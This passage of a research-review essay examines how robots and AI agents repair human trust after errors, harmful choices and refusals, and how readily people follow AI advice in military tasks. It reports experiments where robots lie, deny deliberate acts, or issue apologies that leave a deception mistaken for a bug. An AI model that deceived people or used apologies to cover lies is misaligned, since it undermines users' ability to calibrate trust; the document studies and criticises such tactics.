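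Kox and colleagues suggest that the apology failed with soldiers because it broke with military custom. A few soldiers told them afterwards that "I was wrong" or "I misjudged the situation" would be normal, but that they would rarely say "I am sorry". This explanation is plausible, and a follow-up study could test it by giving soldiers only the admission used in the mountain scenario, "The advice I gave you was wrong". The study with soldiers did not test that admission without an expression of regret.

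But the experiment doesn't establish that soldiers respond less to apologies than civilians do. An effect can be significant in one sample and not in another even if the effects are about the same size. Showing a difference requires comparing the effects directly, and the researchers analysed the samples separately. Soldiers regained slightly more trust overall than civilians (0.73 points against 0.57). The samples also differed in age and sex, so even a real difference might not have come from military culture.

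Before the error, the drone said it was 70% certain that the floor was clear and advised the viewer to move forward. Taken literally, that leaves a 30% chance of danger. By the reasoning used earlier for ambushes, moving forward makes sense only if meeting the danger would be less than about 3.3 times (1 / 0.3) as bad as being careful. With bombs in the building, the advice was reckless. A person who took the number seriously should have trusted the report and rejected the recommendation, but the questionnaire gave only one trust score for the drone, so it couldn't separate trust in the report from trust in the recommendation.

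### Twenty-two experiments together

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan conducted a meta-analysis of 22 experiments on robots, with 3,763 participants. In each experiment, some participants met a robot that made no attempt to repair trust. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that repair attempts had a small but statistically significant effect overall. Apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood considers the benefit too small to be useful in practice and thinks researchers should change their approach.

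By a common convention, a small effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary around the average). In the house search, the standard deviation of civilians' recoveries of trust was about 0.8 points on a six-point scale, judging by the margins of error that Kox and colleagues give. A small effect would have been about 0.16 points. The apology added 0.46 points, or a little under 0.6 standard deviations, so the civilian experiment looks like one of the more favourable results, and some apologies will probably do less to repair trust.

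An average can also hide the fact that some repairs work and others backfire. Esterwood's *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists apologies, explanations, denials and promises as the four common strategies. An apology is supposed to restore trust by encouraging forgiveness, and the paper attributes the effect of an explanation to the information it gives. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a proposal for how robots should detect and handle their own failures, cites experiments in which denying responsibility sometimes left people with less trust than no repair. An apology in which the robot blamed itself did better.

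Results also conflict on whether denial repairs trust. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), a justification, a promise to do better and a denial each repaired trust. Kox deliberately left denial out of her experiments because she thinks designers should not let agents lie, even if lying would help in the short term.

### When the robot fails again

One error followed by one apology is the easiest case. A robot that works with someone for months will make several errors, and people can then check what it said after the previous one against its record.

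Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made three mistakes and tried to repair trust after each one. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), apologies, denials, explanations and promises never fully restored trust. Esterwood advised making sure a robot has mastered a task before it tries to win back trust, or it may lose that trust for good.

It isn't clear that the third error has any special effect. Take the player from the earlier calculation, whose starting belief was worth ten successes and one failure. Three misses in a row would lower the estimated reliability from 10/11 (0.91) to 10/14 (0.71), and the robot would then need 30 correct pieces of advice in a row to return to 0.91 (40/44). A player who still distrusted it after three polite apologies would just be judging it by its record. To show that people give up after three errors, researchers would need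 to find that trust falls more sharply at the third error than the record justifies, or that it doesn't recover once the robot has improved. *When Robots Say No* (2025) also notes that when a robot keeps erring, trust may not have time to recover before the next error.

Promises are the riskiest of the common repairs, because the next failure breaks them. Research summarised in *WSM-Aware HRI* found that trust dropped more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler repairs. In *Robot Broken Promise*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues studied a different kind of repeated failure, in which a robot's words did not match its actions. Their online experiment compared apologies that came with warnings or promises.

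A sharper drop doesn't by itself show that people are angry about the broken promise. Suppose a robot has been failing on 20% of tasks and promises that it won't happen again. The person thinks there is an even chance that the engineers have fixed the fault, which would cut the failure rate to 2%. They now expect failure on

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11,

or 11% of tasks. If the robot fails again, the probability that the fault has been fixed falls from 50% to 0.01 / 0.11, or about 9%, and the expected failure rate rises to about 18%. Someone who heard no promise would have expected 20% all along and had little to revise. The promise led to a steeper fall, but mainly because it had raised expectations first. If trust ended up *below* the level of people who never heard a promise, that would be better evidence that the broken promise had done damage of its own, for instance to belief in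 the robot's honesty.

The number of errors may affect whether people give a robot more work, as well as how they rate it. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people became less willing to give a robot another task after as few as two errors. The robot's apologetic expressions made them feel much better about communicating with it, but restored their belief in its competence only partly and in its decisions only modestly. The researchers recommend that robots combine these expressions with corrective action and, on information tasks, show evidence people can check, such as a photograph of the workspace. That sounds right for a scout, because a second scan of the path gives the player information about the next stretch that an apology doesn't.

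*A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) supports the same conclusion. In this online experiment, a robot violated trust repeatedly and gave a repair message each time. Compensation was the most effective repair. It increased trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again, and reduced their discomfort. Of the six components, the closest to compensation is an offer of repair, which neither of the Kox experiments on apologies included.

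Kox's experiments can't show how the effect of an apology changes with repeated use on a long mission. She suspects that hearing the same sentence in the same tone would irritate people and make the apology seem like a gimmick. A language model could vary the wording and answer questions about what went wrong, but she warns that it could also lead people to overtrust an unreliable agent by making it sound as if it understood its errors. In an online study with 357 people, *Can “AI” Repair Trust*, Konopka and Wiesche (2025) compared two kinds of repair by a conversational agent that made errors: human-like repairs, such as an apology, and system-like ones, such as an explanation of the particular output. They see potential in both, but an online conversation involves none of the danger or time pressure of a patrol.

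### Why the results are so mixed

Some of the disagreement is what one would expect by chance from small experiments. The 22 studies in the meta-analysis had an average of 171 participants. Suppose a typical study divided them into four groups of about 43, and an apology always raised trust by a fifth of a standard deviation. Only about 15% of comparisons between an apology and silence would then be statistically significant. Most researchers would report that apologies don't work, and the few who reported that they do would overestimate the benefit.

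Researchers have nonetheless proposed several theories. Richard Pak and Ericka Rovira, in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023), draw on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion. It holds that people weigh a message carefully when they have the attention and motivation to think, and otherwise respond to surface cues. In Kox's summary of their argument, an expression of regret contains little information and works almost automatically, so a heavy workload should hardly weaken it, though its effect may fade quickly. An explanation works only if the person has the attention to follow it.

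The mountain patrol results partly fit this account. Players had just been in a fight, and regret seemed to repair trust more than the explanation did. The account also predicts that the benefit of regret would fade, but players last rated their trust after the third piece of advice, so the study can't show whether it did. The study also didn't vary how busy players were. The account can be tested by giving half of the players a demanding second task, which should weaken the effect of explanations more than that of regret.

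*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) summarises a finding by Esterwood and Robert that apologies work better on people who think a robot can feel, and explanations work better on people who think it acts with intent. This would explain why apologies work on some people and not others. It would also be a reason for caution, because if the robot feels nothing, apologies work best on people who are mistaken about it.

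The cause a robot gives for its error may also matter. Kox and colleagues cite an experiment in which a human-like agent repaired trust best when it blamed itself, while a machine-like agent did so best when it blamed something external. The mountain robot had a robot's body and a computerised male voice, and in its explanation it blamed both the enemy's misleading weapon and its own wrong conclusion.

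The effect of an apology also depends on the recipient's disposition. In *Having the Right Attitude* (2022), Esterwood and Robert gave 100 participants one of the four common repairs over three violations. How well the repairs worked depended on people's attitudes, especially after the second violation and especially for promises. *Would You Trust Me Now* (2025) found that generally trusting people were more receptive to apologies. That seems to conflict with the study of facial and audio expressions, in which optimistic participants were largely indifferent to apologies because they accepted a single failure as normal, while pessimistic participants wanted to see the robot correct its mistake. Perhaps trusting people accept apologies gladly but don't need them, but it's just as possible that the two studies measured different things.

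The timing of an apology may also matter. Kox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an apology straight after the error had no effect, but one at the next decision restored trust. They say their result contradicts this, but the contradiction is weaker than they suggest, because their robot apologized only after players had completed a questionnaire and resumed the game, and they measured trust after its next piece of advice. *When Robots Say No* tests an even earlier message, an explanation given during the violation, much like that of the robot dog that explained its detour as it left the planned route.

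Finally, researchers don't agree on what counts as a repair that worked. In the study of robot voices, people trusted a modern synthetic voice more than the robot's default voice when playing a game, and said the opposite in questionnaires. The outcome matters for apologies as well. Kox and colleagues cite *I Don't Believe You* (2019), an experiment with 82 people, as showing that denial repairs trust better than an apology when a robot has violated integrity. But participants who met exactly that combination were significantly more likely to retaliate against the robot. Whether denial "worked" depends on which of these one counts. (Deliberate violations raise further problems of their own.)

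With this many possible explanations, researchers can easily find one for any result after seeing it. The soldiers' indifference could come from military custom, their view of machines, their disposition or the size of the sample, and the house search can't show which. Researchers should credit a theory only when they have used it to predict who will respond to which message before collecting the data.

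### An experiment that could settle it

The dispute over the mountain patrol arises from a few features of its design, all of which could be changed. Researchers could have players rate the robot after the error, sort them by that rating, and then assign them to messages at random. The groups would start with similar ratings, and regression to the mean would affect them all alike. One group should hear nothing and another a neutral remark as long as the apology, to separate the effect of the apology's content from that of hearing a voice. Other groups should hear an admission, an expression of regret and an explanation, separately and together. Another group could see the robot scan the path again without apologizing.

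After the message, the robot should give several more all-clears, some of them wrong. Players should be free to ignore the robot, and their choice should have consequences for time or safety. That would show whether an apology corrects undertrust or only makes people more compliant. Several more errors later in the mission would show whether the apology's effect lasts.

All this would take far more people than researchers in this field usually recruit. By a standard rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups requires about 16 / *d*² people in each. That is 16 people per group for a difference of one standard deviation, roughly the size of the groups in the original mountain mission, and 400 for a fifth of a standard deviation. Adjusting for each player's rating before the apology would reduce the 400 to about 256 if the earlier and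 later ratings correlate at 0.6. Even with that adjustment, comparing just three groups (silence, a bare admission and a full apology) would require nearly 800 people, about 12 times as many as played the original mission.

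## Is a harmful choice harder to forgive than an error?

Most of the apologies described so far came after an agent had failed to detect a danger. But an agent that picks the route may also take the quickest path because the mission is running late, even though it has rated that path as risky. Kox and colleagues tested in 2025 whether people find such a choice harder to forgive than a missed explosive.

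Forty-four students, mostly Dutch and aged 18 to 28, played a scout on two missions of about 12 minutes each, in a virtual forest and a deserted village. They were ordered to inspect the area for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as possible. A partner who could detect explosives led the way, and they had to stay close behind. Half followed a human soldier and half followed a four-legged robot. An experimenter in the next room controlled both characters. Participants with the human partner met this person beforehand, while the others believed the robot acted on its own.

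On each mission, the partner first led the participant safely past an explosive. After its second instruction, there was a startling but harmless explosion a few metres ahead. On one mission the partner then admitted that it had given bad advice and explained, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." On the other it said, "I advised you to take the quickest route because we had to keep moving." Both times it acknowledged that it had exposed the participant to danger. Half of the participants heard the error explanation first, and the other half heard the choice explanation first.

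Participants rated the partner from 1 to 5 before the explosion, just after it, and after the explanation and a third instruction, whose outcome they did not yet know. The table gives the average ratings in that order.

| Rating of the partner | Mission with the error explanation | Mission with the choice explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 4.0, 2.4, 3.0 | 4.2, 2.4, 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.8, 3.1, 3.8 | 4.0, 3.2, 2.7 |
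| Integrity | 3.9, 3.0, 3.8 | 4.1, 3.1, 3.2 |

All three ratings rose after the error explanation. Benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels, while ability regained 0.6 of the 1.6 points it had lost. After the choice explanation, ability rose by about as much, integrity hardly moved, and benevolence fell by another half point. Participants also liked the partner less when it had made a choice. None of this differed detectably between the human and the robot.

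This comparison is stronger than the one in the mountain patrol, because the same people heard both explanations and their ratings just before each one were nearly identical. Every mission included an explanation, so ability ratings may have recovered partly because people walked on for a while without another explosion. That can't explain why benevolence ratings rose after one explanation and fell after the other.

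The wording is a bigger problem, because the partner admitted a failure only when it blamed its sensor. Kox and colleagues think this admission may have worked as an apology, so the gap in benevolence could partly reflect the difference between a partner that admits a failure and one that defends itself. Testing a partner that says taking the quick route was wrong would separate the effect of the admission from that of the harmful choice. Participants also learned only halfway through the mission that their safety was not the partner's top priority. Kox and colleagues suspect that this late disclosure seemed dishonest and kept perceived integrity low, and they suggest testing what happens when people know the partner's priorities from the start.

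### A grudge or a correct inference?

The benevolence questions included the statement "My partner is interested in my well-being". A participant who had just heard that the partner put time ahead of their safety had good reason to rate that statement lower, whether or not they felt betrayed.

The choice also tells the participant something about future advice. Suppose a shortcut saves ten minutes and carries a 5% risk of serious injury. Taking it makes sense only if the injury is less bad than losing

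10 / 0.05 = 200 minutes.

A player who thinks an injury is as bad as losing 2,000 minutes would accept a risk of at most 10 / 2,000, or 0.5%, to save the same ten minutes. The player and the partner will disagree about any ten-minute shortcut with a risk between 0.5% and 5%, and perhaps about riskier ones. As with the scout that ranked speed above safety, the player should overrule the partner on those shortcuts but can still rely on it elsewhere.

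If the lasting loss of trust comes from what people infer about the partner's priorities, it should be smaller among people who share those priorities. Kox and colleagues expect soldiers to mind the choice less than the students did, because military training may put the mission first, but their study included no soldiers. The drop in liking suggests that social judgement also played a part. Both explanations can be true, since people can understand a partner's priorities correctly and dislike the partner for them.

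The recovery after the error is harder to justify. Ratings of the partner's ability went up even though it had said that its sensor was too weak and gave no sign that anyone would replace it. Participants' comments suggest that some separated the partner from its equipment. One wrote of the robot, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect." That excuse makes sense for a soldier, who can exchange a poor detector for a better one, but a robot will approach the next explosive with the same sensor.

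Kox and colleagues can't say whether the loss of benevolence would have changed what people did, because participants had to follow the partner throughout. Participants' stated willingness to take it on another mission did not differ significantly between the two explanations.

### When a robot refuses to help

An agent can also let someone down by refusing a request. In *When Robots Say No*, 38 adults (14 in person and 24 online) played a 20-minute firefighting game with a robot that searched the building along a preprogrammed route. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help and stayed away for 30 seconds. The players could not see that it was helping a bystander leave the building. It told half of them only "I'm busy" and told the others that it first had to help someone evacuate. Players rated their trust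 from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

| Message | Trust before the refusal | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust. But by the end, players who had heard it had regained almost all of the trust they had lost, while the other group had regained about half. The researchers suggest that people react emotionally to the rejection first and think about the reason later. Players may also have been waiting for evidence, and the robot's return made its excuse easier to believe.

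A longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, gives weaker evidence that the explanation helped than the paper claims. Average trust fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two were almost the same size.

Both this robot and the partner in the minefield made a choice that disadvantaged the player. Explaining the choice helped the robot but not the partner, probably because of the reasons they gave. Most people would agree that helping a bystander in a burning building matters more than putting out a fire, so the robot's reason showed that it shared the player's priorities, while the partner's reason showed that it did not. This is better evidence that people infer an agent's priorities than that they simply resent machines that make choices.

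The comparison is loose, though, because waiting 30 seconds is much milder than nearly walking into an explosion. "I'm busy" is also rude as well as uninformative, so a polite refusal without a reason might have done better. Players could not check the robot's story, and a false one might have repaired trust just as well.

### Unethical teammates

Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Ethical AI*, had 40 teams of two people and one autonomous teammate complete three missions. In each mission, the autonomous teammate did something ethical or unethical, then apologized or denied fault. People with an unethical teammate had less trust in both it and the team as a whole, even though the unethical behaviour did not affect the team's score and the unethical teammates took less time. Neither apologies nor denials effectively restored trust.

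It is not very surprising that the apologies failed, because the teammate did something unethical again on the next mission, and an apology means little after a second offence. The sample was also small for this question, with only ten teams in each of the four combinations of behaviour and response if the researchers split them evenly. Every team heard either an apology or a denial, so the experiment doesn't show whether silence would have been worse.

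A related experiment by Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023) also used teams of three, and someone working for the researchers played the AI. They report that trust in the AI returned to its Mission 1 level by Mission 3. This was not a full recovery, because they first measured trust after Mission 1, when an unethical AI had already misbehaved once. The AI's ethics were mostly unrelated to how much participants trusted the other human on the team, so distrust of the AI generally did not spread to people, as was also the case in the drone crews.

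Participants seem able to separate an agent's ethics from its usefulness. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* describes focus groups with people who had just worked with a simulated teammate that behaved unethically. They trusted the teammate less, but still trusted it to perform its tasks. Lee and See would call this "specific trust", and it roughly matches the result of the shortcut calculation.

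Professionals may also be more forgiving of a machine they think is still developing. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who saw themselves as something like parents to such a machine teammate. They would feel responsible for its unethical acts and might not trust it less because of them, but the same acts would probably lower their trust once they thought it had matured. The pilots were discussing hypothetical machines, so they might react differently to a real one.

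*Trust in human-robot collaboration* (Nagy, 2023) compared an unethical teammate with an incompetent one that did equal damage, a comparison the earlier experiment did not make. In an online game, a person and a scripted robot searched separate parts of a maze for gold coins. After each round, both decided whether to add their coins to a team score, which grew only if both contributed. The robot cooperated for three rounds, then either found no coins or found several and kept them. In both cases, the team scored nothing.

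The published paper, *A robot should compensate for its mistakes*, reports that the selfish robot lost more moral trust and that people were less willing to work with it again. They trusted its performance no more than that of the robot that found nothing, even though it was still finding coins. This supports the claim that people judge a harmful choice more severely than an error, although outright selfishness is easier to condemn than a military trade-off between speed and safety.

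### Apology or denial?

If a choice damages belief in an agent's integrity, admitting to it might make things worse. In a 2004 experiment by Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and others, participants played hiring managers and watched an interview with an accountant accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly. Participants trusted the accountant more after an apology than after a denial when the accusation was not knowing the tax rules, but denial worked better when the accusation was deliberate misfiling (summarised in Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019, *I Don't Believe You*).

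The usual explanation is that people learn much more about someone's honesty from one dishonest act than about their skill from one mistake. Suppose a good guide gives bad directions 5% of the time and a poor guide 20% of the time. If both are equally likely at first, one bad direction lowers the probability that the guide is good from 50% to 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%. Now suppose an honest guide cheats 0.5% of the time and a dishonest one 20% of the time. One known act of cheating lowers the probability that the guide is honest from 50% to 0.005 / 0.205, or about 2%. Someone accused of cheating therefore has much more to lose by admitting it than someone accused of a mistake. But denial only helps while there is doubt about what happened, and Kim's team also found that it backfired if the lie later came out.

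Sebo and colleagues tested the same idea with a small, autonomous humanoid robot. The 82 participants, aged 18 to 32, played a competitive shooting game against it on tablets. Just before the third one-minute round, the robot promised not to freeze the player's spaceship, then froze it during that round. It either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button or celebrated. After the round, it either apologized or denied having pressed the button. Players then had a chance to freeze the robot's ship in return.

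| Robot's reaction to freezing the player | Players who retaliated after an apology | Players who retaliated after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to have hit the wrong button | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| Celebrated | 30.0% | 60.0% |

Retaliation was about twice as common after a denial as after an apology in both rows. In the questionnaire at the end, players who had seen the robot celebrate trusted it slightly more after a denial than after an apology, but the difference was not significant. In the other row, trust was clearly higher after an apology, averaging 3.54 out of 7 compared with 2.73 after a denial. The experiment is therefore good evidence for apologizing after an apparent mistake but weak evidence for denying a deliberate act. The reasoning behind Kim's result hardly applies here, because a robot that cheers as it breaks its promise leaves little room for doubt.

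*The Reason for an Apology Matters for Robot Trust Repair* (Perkins, Khavas and colleagues, 2022) reported the opposite pattern, according to Kox and colleagues, with apologies better suited to violations of integrity and denials to failures of ability. In the laboratory experiment *Would You Trust Me Now*, denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, whether the robot had been incompetent or dishonest.

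The findings may conflict partly because people don't classify a machine's failures as researchers intend. Using 743 observations collected online, Zhang (2021) found that the line between incompetence and lack of integrity is less clear for robots than for people. A player may mistake a broken promise or a false denial for a software bug.

A study from the Georgia Institute of Technology shows how a robot could exploit this confusion. According to SciTechDaily's *Surprising Results What Happens When Robots Lie*, no apology fully restored trust after a robot had deceived people, but a plain "I'm sorry" that did not mention the lie restored the most. Kantwon Rogers, one of the researchers, found this worrying because people tend to assume that false information from a robot is a system error. Because the plain apology leaves people with that wrong explanation, designers who care about calibration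 should reject it, just as they should reject a successful denial.

### Do people judge machines more harshly than each other?

Kox and colleagues expected participants to forgive the robot's error less than the soldier's, and the soldier's choice less than the robot's. They found neither difference. But with 22 people per partner, the study had an 80% chance or better of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.85 standard deviations, by the rule of thumb from the previous section. The human soldier also didn't seem very human, scoring 2.7 out of 5 for human-likeness against the robot's 2.2. Both partners were animated figures that participants could hear but not answer.

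*Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) compared harmful choices with errors, with real money at stake. Forty-four adults lent money to a person or a robot, who supposedly ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes and then shared the earnings. The runs were recordings. In two of the rounds, the runner performed badly, returned less than it had promised, or collected boxes that paid only itself. The lender got back the same amount in all three cases.

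Ratings of the person and the robot did not differ significantly, but people lent more to the robot than to the person after the violations. Alarcon and colleagues warn that their sample was too small, with only about seven people for each combination of partner and violation. They add that participants may have found it confusing for a robot to keep money it can't use.

People's emotions depended more clearly on whether a robot or a person was responsible. In *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* (Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), a failure of ability reduced positive feelings more when the robot was responsible, while a failure of benevolence or integrity reduced them more when the person was. This fits the idea that people expect machines to be competent and other people to be decent.

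However, a master's thesis found that trust fell further after a person's mistake than after a robot's. In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026), participants built block structures with guidance from a person or a robot in the same room. Trust in the person was higher at the start, so it had further to fall. After an apology, an explanation and a promise, trust in the robot returned to its starting level, while trust in the person remained slightly below its starting level. At the end, participants were still less willing to rely on the robot than on the person.

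People may also want machines to make different choices than humans would. Kox and colleagues describe research on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. Participants blamed a human for pulling the lever but blamed a robot for not pulling it. This suggests people want robots to put the greater good first, which is close to the reason the partner in the minefield gave for its route. But people judging a trolley problem are bystanders, whereas Kox's participants were in danger themselves. Her experiment doesn't show whether they would have approved of the quick route if another soldier had been walking it.

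## Do people follow an agent too readily when lives are at stake?

By the earlier ambush calculation, if an ambush is 50 times as bad as a delay, a soldier should act on an "all clear" only when the chance of an enemy ahead is below 1/50, or 2%. At any higher chance, the soldier should heed "take shelter", even if the warning is probably false. If nine out of ten such warnings are false, the chance of an ambush is still 10%, five times the limit.

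The terrain matters too. Take a scout that detects 90% of enemies and raises a false alarm on 10% of empty stretches. If one stretch in ten hides an enemy, the chance of an enemy after an all-clear is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81) ≈ 1.2%,

and the soldier can advance. If one stretch in five hides an enemy, the same calculation gives 2.7%, and the soldier should take shelter whatever the scout reports. The scout works equally well in both places. High stakes therefore do not call for more or less trust in general, because the same soldier should act on a doubtful warning and ignore a fairly reliable all-clear.

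Shooting a civilian and sparing an attacker can both lead to deaths. If the two errors are equally bad, the best choice is whichever is more likely to be right, and making both errors 50 times worse doesn't change that. But higher stakes do make it more worthwhile to spend time checking the agent's advice.

People show automation bias when they follow automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. They may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. They can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject advice that is good enough to follow. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By its account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under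 extreme stress.

### Advice that nobody can check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 undergraduates in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Each student saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, with a tick over a building for enemies or a tilde (~) for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student said which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, the student answered again, and then the student decided whether to fire a missile. Each student did this 12 times and never learned which answers were right.

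To make students take the deaths seriously, the experimenters showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so never firing would not protect the innocent.

About half of the students had a life-sized robot in the room, and the others saw it projected on a wall. The robot turned towards the photographs as if looking at them, but it could not process images. It ran without a hidden operator, and its software made it disagree with the student half the time, whether or not the student was right. Students didn't know this, although the robot had told them that it could make mistakes and the final decisions were theirs.

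Holbrook and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 423 American adults and three on-screen robots: the same humanoid, a talking machine with cameras, and an identical machine that gave its opinions as text.

| Result | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
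| Missile decisions that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answer. Whether the robot was in the room made no detectable difference. Online, when the robot disagreed, people reversed 67.9% of their answers for the humanoid, 68.9% for the talking machine and 65.1% for the machine that used text, so a human-like manner had little effect.

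The students' figures also show which answers they gave up. Let *a* be the share of correct first answers that they reversed when the robot disagreed, and *b* the share of wrong ones. If first answers were as accurate on those trials as on the others, then

0.721*a* + 0.279*b* = 0.583 (all reversals)

0.721(1 − *a*) + 0.279*b* = 0.538 (correct final answers).

Solving these gives *a* ≈ 0.53 and *b* ≈ 0.72. Students were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, which suggests they had some sense of when they were guessing. But because they started with far more right answers, in every 100 disagreements they changed about 38 right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 20 wrong ones.

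These shares are approximate. For the online experiment, the same algebra gives reversal rates of 70% for right answers and 62% for wrong ones, but in the paper's own statistical model, people reversed wrong answers more readily. The assumption of equal accuracy probably doesn't hold there. The fall in accuracy applies only to trials on which the robot disagreed. Over all 12 trials, the students would have ended up with about 63% correct.

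Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people are strongly inclined to overtrust unreliable AI. By the usual definition this was overtrust, because people followed worthless advice. It is less clear that they were being unreasonable, since most had a good reason to defer given what they believed. When two independent judges disagree, it is sensible to side with the one who is right more often, and the online participants rated the robot's ability at this task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Students who reversed their answers had been less confident in them (49 out of 100) than students who held firm (66).

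One might expect people to become suspicious of a partner that disagrees half of the time, but 12 trials provide little evidence. Suppose a student is right 72% of the time and a good robot would be right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They would agree on

0.72 × 0.90 + 0.28 × 0.10 ≈ 68%

of the photographs, or about eight out of 12. The actual robot agreed on six. A robot with 90% accuracy would also agree on six or fewer about 16% of the time, so a student who noticed the disagreements couldn't conclude much from them.

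The experiment also had no human adviser. People might have deferred just as often to another student who claimed to have seen the symbol. The results show that uncertain people are easily swayed by a partner they believe is competent, but not that a machine sways them more easily than a person would.

Soldiers also seem to rely more on an agent when they cannot see well. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, recruited 36 active-duty American soldiers and analysed data from 29. In virtual reality, each soldier had to decide whether a camouflaged figure walking towards them from 50 or 75 metres away was a friend or an enemy. In some blocks of trials, the display only drew a box around the figure. In others, it also showed a simulated algorithm's threat estimate, as a bar or a row of dots, which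 grew more accurate as the figure approached.

With the box alone, soldiers were cautious about calling a clearly patterned figure an enemy, and were usually right when they did. Adding the threat estimate didn't change this for figures that started nearby. For figures that started further away, soldiers were no longer cautious, and the share of "enemy" calls that were wrong rose from 18% to between 33% and 39%. Gardony and colleagues infer that soldiers trusted their own eyes at close range and the algorithm at a distance. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure trust directly. The estimates also didn't clearly reduce errors overall, so relying on them more was not obviously an improvement.

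### When people can look for themselves

People follow wrong advice much less when they have something to check it against. Kahn and colleagues tested this with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. The cadets learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice pictures, they identified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

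The recommendations were scripted and were right or wrong at random. Some came with a statement that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others with a warning that testing was still under way. The researchers compared the cadets, who took part in May 2025, with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022 and were also aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

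| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Answers switched after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier pictures | 20 of 516 | 143 of 1,592 |
| Recorded as rejecting good AI advice, easier pictures | 229 of 516 | 718 of 1,592 |

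The paper's summary tables give higher switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, without explaining the discrepancy. Cadets switched less in both sets of figures. Unlike the public sample, they also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. This is good evidence that their trust was better calibrated, since testing should make advice more credible.

The comparison of overall switching is less convincing, because the cadets were much better at the task. They were right 77% of the time, while the public were right 52% of the time, which is barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is nearly guessing should defer to almost any adviser who seems competent, but a cadet should defer only to one who is right more than 77% of the time. The public might therefore have switched more often because they had more reason to.

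Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice accuracy, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes towards AI, and cadets still followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. These rates are higher than rates calculated from the counts in the table because they leave out the cases in which the AI was right. The adjustment can't remove all the influence of skill, because five practice pictures are a crude measure of it. The researchers think West Point's training helped, which is possible, but they did not compare cadets with and without that training.

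Another problem is that the surveys were three years apart. Kahn and colleagues point out that recognising an aeroplane doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, but trusting an AI to recognise one may. The cadets knew more about AI and were also more sceptical of its accuracy. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while in the public sample agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points.

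The figures for good advice probably overstate algorithm aversion in both groups, because the paper counts advice as followed only if the person switched answers. Agreement from the start would therefore look like rejection. The 516 cases appear to include every AI recommendation that cadets received on the easier pictures. About half of these should have been correct, which would mean that cadets rejected 229 of roughly 258 correct recommendations, or nearly nine out of ten. It is much more likely that many of them had already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

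These results can be roughly compared with those from the drone mission by estimating how often wrong AI advice overturned a right first answer. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, it overturned about 10% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's, compared with 53% for Holbrook's students. The samples differ in many ways, and so did the information people had. An aeroplane can be identified from its wings and tail, but when the photograph of the building reappeared, the building looked the same whichever symbol it had carried.

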